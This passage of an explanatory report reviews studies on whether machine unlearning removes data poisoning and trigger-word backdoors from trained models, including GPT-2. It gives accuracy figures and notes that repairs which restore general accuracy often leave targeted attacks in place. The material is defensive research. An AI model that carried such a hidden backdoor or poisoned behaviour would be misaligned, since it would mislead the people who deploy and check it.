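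Retraining a very large model can be too expensive. *Machine unlearning* is meant to avoid this by adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. The attacks included ones that reduced overall accuracy, caused errors on chosen images or planted a backdoor activated by a trigger word.

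The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after the attack that lowered accuracy in general.

| Treatment | 1.5% of the data poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean records | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses a teacher and a student model | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
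| Three other methods | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poisoned records | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Several methods did more harm than the attack. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%. Further training on the clean records came closest to full retraining. However, it typically failed to remove targeted attacks even when the model's general accuracy was good, so a company that checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

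Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned records move the model further than ordinary records do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move it in a direction that the clean records hardly affect, so training on clean records doesn't reverse that movement.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that most unlearning methods could remove a simple backdoor from the same type of image classifier when given the full list of poisoned records, but results for false labels were inconsistent. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* had found that one method, SSD, could remove a simple backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated records identified. Schoepf and Foster improved on SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. SSD was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, but it didn't remove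 their subtler attack on the same kind of classifier. RTLGuard, the repair method for Verilog models, removed only part of the backdoor's effect.

Unlearning may be useful as a stopgap while a company prepares to retrain a language model. Fully retraining a hotspot detector or an airfoil surrogate takes so little compute that a company has no strong reason to risk unlearning instead.

Once the new model is ready, the company should run it on all the old candidates, including the winners. Where the two models rank designs differently, the company can use the reference solver to check which one was right. This is also the company's best chance to recover a good design that the poisoned model rejected.
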